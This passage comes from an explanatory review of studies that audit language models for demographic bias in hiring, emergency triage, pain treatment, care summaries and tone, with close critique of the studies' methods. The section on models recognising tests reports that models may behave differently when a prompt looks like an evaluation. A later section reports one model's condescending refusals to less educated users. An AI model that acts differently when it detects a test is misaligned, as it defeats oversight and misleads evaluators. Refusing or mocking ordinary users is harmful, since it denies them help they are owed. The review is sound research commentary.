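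Vohra and Ravikiran tested four of their five models with reasoning switched off, so these models answered without first working through the problem in text. The prompts also allowed only a number as the answer. Employers and hospitals may well use models with reasoning switched on. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black job applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. This exploratory test covered only one domain, but it gives no evidence that reasoning would reveal a larger disparity.

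### The order of candidates

Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first candidate in a list ranked 0.11 positions higher than otherwise expected. If a test always listed the white applicant first, this effect would look like racial bias even in a model that ignored race. The risk is greatest when a test requires a strict ranking of identical applications, because position is then the only systematic difference between them apart from the demographic cue. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties for this reason.

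An auditor can keep the advantage of being first from distorting the comparison between groups by balancing the order. Vohra and Ravikiran used Graeco-Latin squares, arrangements in which each race appears equally often in each position and with each level of application quality, so that the advantage helps every group equally. Balancing an audit does not remove the advantage from a real shortlist, where the applicant at the top may still benefit each time.

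Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.094 standard deviations, nearly twice the widest gap between demographic groups (0.049). The confidence interval for the difference between the two effects included zero, so the data do not show that position matters more than demographics.

### When models recognise the test

Lukk compared two ways of presenting claimants side by side. In transparent sets, the requests were identical except for the names. In disguised sets, each request described a different situation, so that no single prompt looked like a test of race. When dividing $10,000 among claimants of different races, the typical model gave everyone the same amount in every transparent set but in only 2% of disguised ones. The average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 in transparent sets to $121 in disguised ones.

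Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the transparent sets as tests and responded in a socially desirable way. Some of the increase could also be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction. Random variation raises such an average, and there is more random variation when the models stop splitting the money equally.

Equal splitting may also be the correct response to identical requests. Lukk points out that the models rarely split the money equally when transparent requests differed in the cause of need, which makes the behaviour look specific to race and gender. But the cause of a person's need, unlike a name, could reasonably affect a donor's decision. A better comparison would vary another detail that is irrelevant to the decision.

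Vohra and Ravikiran made that comparison using applications that were identical except for the applicant's hobbies or neighbourhood. In a separate session, they showed each model the prompt it had received earlier and asked what the prompt was for, as either a multiple-choice or an open-ended question.

| Applications in the set | Sets tied | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, own words |
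|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, different races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different, different races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different, same race and sex | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models tied every set of otherwise identical applications, whether or not race varied, so the ties were not specific to race. They also mistook the hobby sets for fairness tests, so the experiment cannot show whether the models tied applications because they recognised a test or because they treat identical people identically. A ranking of such applications gives no information about what a model would do with real applicants.

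The multiple-choice question was a poor measure. Models picked "fairness test" for 74% of sets that contained no demographic contrast, apparently because the option was there. When they used their own words, they almost never described disguised sets as fairness tests, and never described single applications that way. It is therefore unlikely that the models recognised the rating task as a test and hid a bias in it.

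Other experiments show more directly that models can change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a sentence to each prompt in a donation task saying that it was part of an evaluation. This greatly reduced bias in almost all the models, although the bias was towards the models' own values, not towards a demographic group. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), models used gender-neutral pronouns more often when the prompt drew attention to testing and gender. An obvious test could also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions will have no consequences.

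### The audit or the model?

Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit's verdict depends more on how the audit is built than on demographic bias. Their results support this only in part. The verdict was the same whether the models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked them. Two rewordings of the instructions made no difference once every group had the same applications, and neither did having the models submit decisions through a software function, as an automated hiring system might. The order of the applications affected the rankings, but balancing the order kept it from affecting the comparison between groups.

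The evidence that test design can create or hide a disparity is stronger for demographic cues, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not vary. In Törnberg's experiments, switching from names to dialect reversed the hiring result for all 19 models, so the cue mattered more than the choice of model.

On other tasks, the choice of model matters a great deal. Rickman's audit of care records applied the same method to the same records and found gender differences in Gemma but none in Llama 3. Young and Matthews found that the share of replies recommending the high opioid dose for the white male patient ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings, a much wider range than any gap between patient groups. This range shows differences in prescribing rather than a demographic disparity, and some of it may come from differences in prompt format and software. Still, the choice of system could affect a patient's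 treatment far more than the patient's race would.

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) varied both the test and the model, though it measured agreement with stereotypes, not decisions about people. Eight models judged 200 statements under many prompts. With three equivalent wordings, a model's answer changed for 10.5% of statements, compared with 6.3% when the researchers repeated one wording three times. For nine of the 28 possible pairs of models, the task format changed which model appeared less biased.

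Gan and colleagues also compared ways of allocating 200 replies per model across prompts. When they used a single prompt for all 200, the bias score differed from the average over all 360 prompts by 10.6 percentage points. When they spread the 200 replies at random across the prompts, the difference fell to 1.9 points.

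## Do models give identical patients different triage and treatment?

Sometimes they do, but how much a patient's identity matters depends on the decision. In the main medical audits, changing the patient's identity changed mental health referrals by tens of percentage points in some models. The average effects on triage were mostly much smaller, and a recent audit of pain treatment found no difference that remained statistically significant after correcting for all the tests it ran.

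### Thirty-two descriptions of the same patient

The largest of these audits appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), researchers at the New York medical school gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic. They repeated each case with 32 patient backgrounds, varying race, gender identity, sexual orientation, income and housing, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

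*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), a smaller first version of the study, gives more detail. It used 500 synthetic cases and 23 backgrounds to test GPT-4o and eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Phi-3 families. Mahmud Omar also led the review of 24 studies described earlier. All the models tested date from 2024, so the results describe models that are now old.

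Each model answered four questions about every version of a case:

- Is the patient urgent or not?
- What further tests does the patient need, from none up to advanced imaging such as CT or MRI?
- Where should treatment take place, from outpatient care up to intensive care?
- Does the patient need a mental health assessment?

Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the published study found differences in triage, testing, treatment and mental health assessment. The models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive interventions or mental health assessment. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and often recommended basic tests or no tests for low- and middle-income patients. The key differences remained statistically significant after correction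 for multiple comparisons.

In the first version, across all nine models, Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients were about 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to be labelled "urgent" than the same patient with no identity stated. The increase for mental health assessment was larger, ranging from 2.5 to 32 points for gay, bisexual, transgender and homeless patients.

The effects on testing and treatment were also modest. Qwen 2 72B moved high-income patients up by 0.22 of a step on the four-step testing scale. Phi-3.5 Mini moved homeless patients up by 0.23 of a step on the scale from outpatient care to intensive care. Omar and colleagues calculated their invasiveness score by averaging the answers on urgency, testing and place of treatment, so a patient could score higher without any recommendation for surgery.

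Omar and colleagues concluded that these biases did not depend on a model's size or on whether it was open. For mental health, however, the average gap between a labelled patient and the unlabelled one was 2.2 points in Gemma 2 9B but 25.0 points in Qwen 2 72B.

For triage, the same measure ranged from 0.7 to 2.3 points, and some of that is probably noise. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so they couldn't measure how much a model's answers vary between runs. They also averaged the size of the gaps regardless of direction, so random differences didn't cancel out. If 5% of a model's triage decisions changed at random between runs, 500 cases would produce an average gap of about 0.8 points even if the model ignored identity, which is far too small to explain a gap of 25 points.

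### Two baselines

The published study compared each model's answers with two baselines: the model's answer to the same case with no identity stated, and physicians' judgment of what the case required.

Comparisons against these baselines measure different things. Suppose physicians would refer 5 of 100 patients for a mental health assessment. A model refers 20 of them when the notes don't mention identity, and 33 when each note describes the patient as gay. The model refers patients described as gay 6.6 times as often as physicians would, but only 1.65 times as often as it refers the same patients without that label. Of the 28 referrals beyond what physicians would make, 15 come from a general tendency to refer too many people.

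The study's best-known figure compares the models' recommendations with the physicians' baseline. Healthcare Innovation reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, an article that summarises the study, instead gives the figure as six to seven times more often "than other groups". The reported comparison does not support this much stronger claim about the effect of identity.

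The unlabelled baseline also has a weakness, because adding any label to a note implies that someone thought the detail worth recording. Omar and colleagues list five cases in which most of the models switched to recommending a mental health assessment once the note stated an identity. One was a 45-year-old with a back injury from lifting a heavy box. In four of the five, the switch also happened when the label was "heterosexual", so the models were partly reacting to the mention of sexual orientation itself. This does not explain the overall result, because across all the cases LGBTQIA+ patients got far more referrals than heterosexual patients.

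Two physicians reviewed the cases in which at least five models changed their answer and found no clinical reason for an assessment. Depression is more common in some of these groups, and a later section discusses whether that could justify a different answer.

The researchers also questioned GPT-4o about 40 of its own inconsistent referrals. In 30 of them it explicitly cited the patient's identity, for example by arguing that LGBTQIA+ patients are more vulnerable to mental health problems, and it withdrew 20 of those 30 when challenged. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* presents a figure of 67%, apparently the same result, as a reduction in bias achieved by prompting. That reading is generous, because models often change their answers when a user objects, whether or not the user is right, and a hospital would have to notice the bad referral before it could object.

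### Sex and race together

Lee and colleagues looked for disparities that appear only when sex and race combine. They took patients from a small public sample of MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of real emergency visits to a Boston hospital, and had seven models assign a triage level to each of the 12 versions of every patient. They also tested four of the models with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, which made 11 setups in all.

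After correction, race had a significant effect in seven of the 11 setups and sex in four. GPT-4o mini had the widest gap, rating Native Hawaiian women about two thirds of a level more urgent than white men (average levels of 2.38 and 3.05). Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, showed no significant effect of sex or race.

These results are based on few patients. The averages for GPT-4o mini under the ordinary prompt are all multiples of 1/65, and those for Claude 3 Sonnet are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests samples of only 65 and 42 patients. The averages for Gemini and o3-mini are consistent with a sample of 190. Lee and colleagues set the temperature to 0 but did not report rerunning any prompts to measure random variation in the answers.

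They also describe white men as the least preferred group in every model. Their figures show this in only four of the 11 setups, counting one tie. White men were never the most preferred group, but that is weak evidence, because if the order of the 12 groups were random in each setup, any particular group would miss first place in all 11 about 38% of the time.

Where Lee and colleagues found large differences, models usually gave minority patients more urgent levels than white men, and the Mount Sinai study found the same for Black patients. This pattern is hard to explain if models simply copy human prejudice. Lee and colleagues suggest that it may be a side effect of training models to behave well, but they did not test the idea.

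### Swapping the patient's sex

*EQUITRIAGE*, the 2026 audit by Young and Matthews, tested the effect of a patient's sex on a much larger scale. It used 9,346 pairs of notes built from the same Boston database. Each note listed the patient's complaint, vital signs, pain score and medications. The second note in each pair changed the patient's sex and replaced the first name with one typical of the other sex and the same race, so "Keisha, 59-year-old female" became "DeShawn, 59-year-old male".

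Five models assigned each patient an ESI level, and their flip rates ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%. The two middle columns of the table below show the flips in each direction, calculated from the ratios that *EQUITRIAGE* reports. The last column gives the flip rate for the same pairs after the auditors removed the name, age and sex from both notes.

| Model | Flip rate, sex swapped | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent | Flip rate, identity removed |
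|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

*EQUITRIAGE* treats every flip rate above 5% as evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. Young and Matthews chose that threshold before the test and did not base it on measured noise. They measured a noise floor only for Gemini, the 0.4% described earlier.

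The last column provides a better check. The two notes in a pair differed only in name and sex, so removing both should leave identical notes, and any remaining flips should be noise. If so, the noise floor was about 12% for DeepSeek and 13% for Mistral, which accounts for their entire flip rates. Nemotron flipped more often when the notes were identical than when the patient's sex changed. Only Gemini and GPT-4.1 Nano flipped clearly more often when the sex changed. The comparison is imperfect, because removing the age may itself make a model less stable, but it leaves little reason to read the 43.8% as gender bias.

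Among the flips, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent than the man 2.15 times as often as the reverse (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 2.44). Gemini's ratio was 1.34, and its interval also excluded 1. Nemotron slightly favoured women, and the other two models showed no clear direction.

DeepSeek has a real disparity between women and men even though its flip rate is no higher than its noise. Women fared worse in 8.2% of pairs and men in 3.8%, a net difference of 4.4 percentage points. Nemotron's flip rate was almost four times DeepSeek's, but its net difference was only 1.8 points.

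DeepSeek's disparity was concentrated in chest pain, where it rated the woman less urgent in 91 flips and the man less urgent in 10. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83 to 1. An undertriaged patient with chest pain may be having a heart attack, and doctors have long investigated women's heart symptoms less thoroughly than men's. Gemini's age pattern differed from the one in deaths after a heart attack, where the gap between women and men is widest among younger patients. Its disparity appeared only from age 45 and was largest among patients over 65.

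A follow-up test on DeepSeek separated the effect of the patient's stated sex from that of the name. When only the stated sex changed, the model still rated women as less urgent 1.57 times as often as men. Swapping one name for another of the same sex and race changed almost as many ratings, but in no consistent direction. The stated sex clearly affects this model's ratings, while the changes after a name swap look like noise.

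The same follow-up is much harder to interpret for Gemini. Changing only the patient's sex produced a flip rate of 19.2%, higher than the 11.7% for changing both sex and name, and the flips had no consistent direction. *EQUITRIAGE* attributes this to an interaction between the two cues. But the follow-up ran on a different service, and the number of replies shows that the auditors did not rerun the original notes there. Each comparison therefore changed the service as well as the patient's sex, and the change of service could have caused many of the flips.

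A hospital could easily miss a disparity like DeepSeek's, because it is visible only when the same patient is presented as both a woman and a man. The model put women and men in the two most urgent levels at rates that differed by only 2.4 points, well within Young and Matthews's acceptable limit of 5 points. Within each level, women and men were also admitted to hospital at almost the same rates.

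None of this tests triage as nurses practise it, because the notes left out how the patient looked, walked and breathed. The models also matched the nurses' recorded levels exactly in only 35% to 44% of cases. Gemini put 1.6% of patients in level 1, while nurses had put 16.8% of this sample there.

### A comparison with nurses

A model's disparity matters less if the nurse it assists has a larger one. The nurse's disparity is hard to measure because nobody can send the same patient to the same nurse twice, once as a woman and once as a man.

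In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025), Ariel Guerra-Adames and colleagues tested indirectly whether nurses triage men and women differently. They trained a language model on past triage records until it could predict the level a nurse would assign. They then changed the patient's sex in each record, kept the clinical content, and compared the two predictions. If nurses tend to rate women as less urgent, a model trained to predict their ratings should do the same.

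*EQUITRIAGE* reports that a model trained on nurses' triage records from more than 150,000 admissions to Bordeaux University Hospital assigned a less urgent level about 2.1% more often when the patient was female. The method has two weaknesses. The model was first trained on general text, so some of the disparity may come from that text rather than from the nurses' decisions. Nurses also see the patient, and if men and women with the same written record tend to look different on arrival, the model will learn to use sex as a substitute for what the record leaves out.

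*EQUITRIAGE* describes its disparities as substantially larger than the French one, but it compares ratios between flips, such as 2.15 to 1, with a difference in how often women get a less urgent level. The net differences are more comparable to the French figure. If that figure is in percentage points, it falls between Gemini's 1.7 and DeepSeek's 4.4. On this rough comparison, DeepSeek treats women worse than French nurses do, Gemini treats them about the same, and the other three models treat them better or no differently. The hospitals, triage scales and patients all differed, so the ranking could easily change in a direct test.

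### Pain and opioids

Human clinicians also treat pain unequally. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. They also cite a large body of research showing that Black patients receive less pain relief than white patients. Their November 2026 audit tested whether models do the same.

In the first of its two studies, four open-weight models assessed only six cases, and no group's pain ratings or opioid recommendations differed significantly from the white man's. The data ruled out any difference in pain ratings as large as one point out of ten. The opioid result was uninformative because the confidence intervals stretched to about 20 percentage points or more in either direction, so the study could have missed a gap twice as large as the one between men and women in the emergency patients.

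The second study covered 24 configurations of 17 models (a configuration is a model with particular settings, such as reasoning on or off). It added the 50 clinician-written Q-Pain cases, which 17 of the configurations answered. No difference remained statistically significant after correction across the whole study. Six remained significant after a narrower correction, all in favour of Black patients. The largest of these for opioids was in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on, which offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to white men. When the patient's race was stated, 15 of the 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than white patients', typically by 0.03 points.

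Unlike *EQUITRIAGE*, this audit measured how often every configuration changed its answer when asked the same question again (the noise floor). Changing the patient's identity typically changed an answer only half a percentage point more often than this, and at most 4.2 points more often.

The Q-Pain cases gave the models limited room to discriminate. Nine of the 17 configurations offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly have offered him one more often. The clinician who wrote the 50 cases considered an opioid appropriate in all of them, so the test cannot show whether a model is quicker to refuse one group when the case is doubtful. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, treated patients equally but not very usefully. For each of the six original cases, it gave a fixed pain rating whoever the patient was.

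The white man got the high opioid dose least often from Gemma 3 12B (6% of replies) and most often from Llama 3.2 3B (93%), both small open-weight models. The three commercial models ranged from 26% for GPT-4.1 mini to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemma's 6% came from a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. A copy that ran at higher numerical precision on an outside company's servers chose the high dose in 31% of replies, so a hospital that audits one copy cannot assume that the result holds for another.

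*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an evaluation of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication than men. Young and Matthews included several Qwen models and found no consistent difference in pain ratings between women and men, but the two studies used different Qwen versions and different questions.

### Why the audits disagree

The studies disagree partly because some report flip rates and others report average differences. A flip rate of 43.8% appears to contradict an audit that found no significant differences after correction. After accounting for noise, the clearest disparity in *EQUITRIAGE* is a net 4.4 points, in one model.

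The pain audit could have missed an effect of that size. In 68 of the 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases, the data could not rule out a difference of more than 5 points in opioid offers. The first version of the Mount Sinai study found even smaller effects on urgency, under 2 points. Fifty cases are too few to reliably detect differences this small, but the 9,346 pairs in *EQUITRIAGE* are enough.

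The audits also tested different characteristics. The largest effects in the Mount Sinai study involved homelessness, sexual orientation and gender identity, which none of the other three audits included. A model could treat Black and white patients alike and still refer nearly every homeless patient for a mental health assessment. Mental health referrals may also be unusually easy to influence, because an emergency note about back pain contains almost no information about mental health, leaving the demographic label as the main clue.

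Young and Matthews suggest that newer models are less biased. In their account, GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated groups differently on the Q-Pain cases, models from 2023 repeated racial myths about medicine, and recent models show no measurable disparity in pain assessment because developers have trained the most direct bias out of them. This fits the evidence on race and pain fairly well, but not the evidence on sex and triage, where Gemini 3 Flash disadvantaged women even though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the pain audit. The task seems to matter at least as much as the model's age, but no study has yet given the same models both tasks.

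The audits differ most on whether step-by-step reasoning reduces disparities. Lee and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts removed the significant race effects in both Claude models, but not in the two GPT-4o models. In *EQUITRIAGE*, such a prompt raised the flip rate of four models to between 47% and 64%, and DeepSeek's net disadvantage for women roughly doubled, to about 8.6 points. But the prompt also made the triage results much worse. Gemini put 93% of patients in level 1, the most urgent. Young and Matthews think that listing risk factors made the models overcautious. A simpler explanation may be that the script that extracted the answers sometimes picked up the "1" from the first numbered reasoning step. Either way, triage results this poor are weak evidence about whether reasoning makes a working triage model fairer.

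## Do some groups get less accurate answers or a different tone?

A model can assign two patients the same triage level and still help one of them less, by giving that patient a wrong answer, a less detailed care plan or a colder reply. Researchers have measured large gaps in accuracy between groups, mostly with prompts written to provoke such gaps. One model described women's and men's care needs in clearly different ways. The evidence for differences in tone is much weaker.

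### Accuracy on questions with a known answer

Accuracy is simpler to score than tone. A researcher changes the patient's demographic group in exam questions and compares how many of the model's answers match the answer key for each group.

In *AMQA*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. They kept 801 in which the patient's demographics should not affect the answer, and removed the demographic details. Language models then wrote six versions of each question, one each for white and Black, male and female, and high-income and low-income patients. That makes 4,806 questions, or 2,403 matched pairs.

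The first version of the test covered five models, which all answered questions about white, male and high-income patients correctly more often than questions about Black, female and low-income patients. The gap ranged from over 10 percentage points for GPT-4.1 to over 28 points for the model with the largest gap. In the current version, which Xiao and colleagues renamed *FairMedQA*, the gaps for 12 models range from 3 to 19 points.

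Changing only the patient's stated sex or race has a much smaller effect. On an older set of questions that does this, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had gaps of 0.5 to 4.2 points, compared with 14 to 20 points on AMQA.

The difference probably comes from how Xiao and colleagues wrote the questions. One model wrote a description of the patient's background that was meant to provoke bias, and another worked it into the question. GPT-4o mini then answered the rewritten question. If its answer matched the one it gave to the neutral question, the description could be revised up to twice. This process favours wording that misleads a model. The paired questions are also not strict counterfactuals, because their added sentences differ, so some of the gap may come from those sentences rather than from the patient's group. The test is still relevant to hospitals because real notes contain details about jobs,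 housing and money, but it measures how far such details can mislead a model and doesn't show how often this happens.

### Who is asking, and how they write

When patients question a model directly, its answers can also depend on what they reveal about themselves. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short user biography before 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which are all now old.

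Claude, GPT-4 and Llama 3 all got fewer of the misconception questions right when the user's biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. On the science questions, Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users, while GPT-4's small drops were not significant. Country of origin mattered less. Among highly educated users from the US, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences, but Claude did worse for Iranians.

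Refusals explain part of Claude's result, because a refusal doesn't count as a correct answer. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused fewer than 2% for the same users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, but in under 1% of those to highly educated users. One reply described a question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

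The researchers acknowledge that the biographies, most of which a model wrote, are caricatures and may exaggerate the effect. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, but one that remembers earlier conversations could collect the same details over time.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine kinds of changes to cancer patients' questions and to health posts from Reddit. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone uncertain or dramatic, added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put everything in capitals or lower case. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med then advised whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit or receive other clinical resources.

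Dramatic language had the largest effect on advice about managing at home, with a shift rate of 12.9%. The rate was 7.8% for swapping the patient's gender, 7.0% for typing errors and 6.4% for extra spaces. The margins of error are about three points, so swapping gender had no clearly greater effect than typing errors. Yang and colleagues found a similar result when they compared gender swaps with paraphrases.

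The changes also made the advice worse. With dramatic language, the models recommended too little care about six percentage points more often. After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. That figure appears to compare the women and men in the data, who had different complaints, so it doesn't isolate the effect of gender.

Gourabathina and colleagues used typing errors and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little computer experience, but did not use messages from such patients. Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages in an uncertain or dramatic tone, and it may also have changed some facts. Tone can also carry medical information, since a patient who is unsure whether her chest hurts has told the model something different from one who is certain.

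### Care plans and case summaries

A care plan has no single correct answer, so researchers ask experts to rate it. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing plans for a heart patient who insults a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. They varied the patient's sex, age, income, education and place of residence to make 96 profiles, and generated 100 plans for each.

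Two cardiology nurses rated 500 of the plans from 1 to 5 for completeness, applicability (how well they would work in practice) and safety. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was between 0.76 and 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows the average differences in points, adjusted for the other characteristics. An asterisk marks differences significant at the 5% level.

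| Comparison | Completeness | Applicability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.34* |
| Urban compared with rural | +0.22* | +0.14* | −0.09* |
| Low income compared with middle income | +0.33* | +0.18* | −0.02 |
| Higher education compared with lower | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

Low-income patients got more complete plans than middle-income patients. Bai and colleagues emphasise that plans for socially advantaged patients were less safe, but they base this on a 0.09-point gap between urban and rural patients. The safety gap in favour of men was almost four times as large.

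That is a nontrivial gap of about seven tenths of a standard deviation. Women's plans were also 10% less likely to include safety management. The scenario may be part of the reason. If GPT-4 treated an angry man as more dangerous than an angry woman, it would add more precautions for him, and the gap might disappear for a calm patient. All 9,600 plans concern the same incident, so the results are precise for that case but provide very little information about others.

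In Rickman's audit, four models summarised male and female versions of 617 care records at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Gemma 7B used physical health terms about 5% more often, and mental health terms about 8% more often, for men than for women. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women.

When summarising a woman's file, Gemma often described the file instead of the woman. A summary about a man might begin "Mr Smith has care needs", while the one about a woman began "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs". In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 as the reasons he had gone into hospital, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications".

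The gap arose because Gemma's summaries left out women's conditions, not because they added false illnesses for men. Rickman searched the summaries from all four models for medical terms that were not in the original records and found only 18 in about 1.6 million checks.

Two models from 2019, BART and T5, also showed some gender differences, but Llama 3 8B showed no significant ones in sentiment, themes or individual words. Rickman got the same results for Gemma and Llama 3 on about 400 synthetic records. However, Llama 3 had also tidied the original records and produced the gender-swapped versions, so it was summarising text it had written itself. This might have made its summaries more even between genders.

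### What can go wrong when a program scores tone

Audits of tone usually rely on programs, because people cannot read thousands of replies. VADER, a common tool designed for social media, gives each text a sentiment score from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). Formality is harder to measure, so researchers use substitutes such as reading level, variety of vocabulary and the share of specialist terms. Programs can also estimate how much empathy a reply expresses.

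Hedging means expressing uncertainty, and programs measure it by counting words such as "might". Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gives each hedging phrase a weight from 1 to 3, adds up the weights and divides by the number of words. A 50-word explanation that contains "unclear" once (weight 3) and "often" twice (weight 1 each) scores 5/50, or 0.10.

Word lists ignore context. Veldanda's list gives "insufficient" the highest weight, so "the applicant's income is insufficient" counts as strong hedging even though it is a firm statement. Formatting can also affect a score. When Gourabathina and colleagues put the cancer patients' messages in capitals, the average sentiment score fell from −0.74 to −0.96.

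The program that scores sentiment may have a gender bias of its own. Rickman tried three such programs on the original records and dropped one that gave significantly different scores to the male and female versions of the same text. The other two hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.09. As summaries got longer, one rated them more positive and the other more negative.

Both of the remaining programs rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men, because those of women mentioned fewer of the women's problems. An auditor who looked only at sentiment might wrongly conclude that Gemma favoured women, even if the scores were accurate.

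Automatic empathy scores can also differ from human judgement. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (2022), users of a support forum liked replies written by AI alone about as much as replies people wrote with AI help. But the AI-only replies got higher automatic empathy scores, probably because the AI had been trained to raise that score.

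Some researchers create a similar problem by using a language model as the judge. Purkayastha and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to make all their judgements about stereotypes. It was also one of the six models they were testing, and no clinician checked its judgements.

### Audits of tone

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice. They paired each of 30 questions with each of eight identities, such as "a younger male immigrant professional", and collected one reply to each combination. Neither model refused to answer any question. GPT-4 hedged more with younger US-born men than with older US-born women, and Llama's replies were less positive towards older immigrant women than towards younger immigrant men.

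The hedging difference is tiny. The averages were 0.73 for the younger men and 0.40 for the older women. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues describe these as rates per 100 words, but every average they report is a multiple of 1/30, so the figures are probably counts per reply. If so, GPT-4 used 22 hedging words in 30 replies to the younger men and 12 in 30 replies to the older women, a difference of ten words in about 4,500.

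This result could easily be due to chance. The researchers compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures in two models, for a total of 224 tests. About 11 would fall below p = 0.05 by chance alone. The smallest p-value they report for hedging or sentiment is 0.012, but a Bonferroni correction for just the 28 pairs on one measure in one model would require a p-value below about 0.0018. They did not correct for multiple comparisons and describe their results as exploratory. They also collected only one reply per prompt, so they couldn't measure how much replies to the same prompt vary.

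Veldanda's audit appears to provide much stronger evidence. In it, five models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B) had to explain a decision that had already been made, such as a rejected loan, to people with different names. The explanations differed between groups on all eight measures of length, tone and style, with p-values below 10⁻⁶².

Those p-values provide almost no evidence about bias. Veldanda ignored the direction of each difference and tested whether the average size was above zero, which it is unless every pair matches exactly. A model that varied its wording at random would also appear biased on this test, and Veldanda did not rerun identical prompts to measure that random variation.

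When Veldanda took direction into account, only four of the 25 differences reported were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. Explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men and gave more reasons. Muslims got fewer reasons than Christians, but that result comes from only eight scenarios. Explanations for racial minorities were two words shorter than those for white people, a difference that was not significant.

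Qwen3's explanations differed most in length, by an average of 74 words per pair, compared with about 13 for Llama 3.3. It sometimes wrote several paragraphs for one name and fewer than ten words for another. This may be because Veldanda capped each reply at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and removed any reasoning before scoring. If Qwen3 used most of its tokens on reasoning, few would be left for the explanation, whatever the person's name.

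An older study, *Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024), found a more consistent pattern when it measured empathy in models' replies to people seeking mental health support. Replies to Black posters showed less empathy than replies to any other group, 2% to 13% below the control group. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not apply to current ones. But tone matters more here than in career advice, because a supportive reply is a large part of the help.

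### When could wording change a decision?

Wording is most likely to matter when someone reads the model's text instead of the original record. If Gemma's summary leaves out delirium, a care manager who reads only the summary cannot prioritize it, but an extra "might" in career advice doesn't change the facts or choices the reader has.

The effect of wording also depends on how much judgement the decision involves. In triage, replacing "reports" with "insists" is unlikely to change a nurse's count of the resources a patient needs, but could affect the nurse's judgement of whether the patient is at high risk. Wording can matter even more in recommendation letters. Omar and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-3.5 used more words about assertiveness and achievement in letters for men, and more about warmth and cooperation in letters for women.

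BART wrote in one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but left this out of the otherwise identical summary for a man. Across all its summaries, BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rickman points out that one such sentence could still affect how a professional treats that woman.

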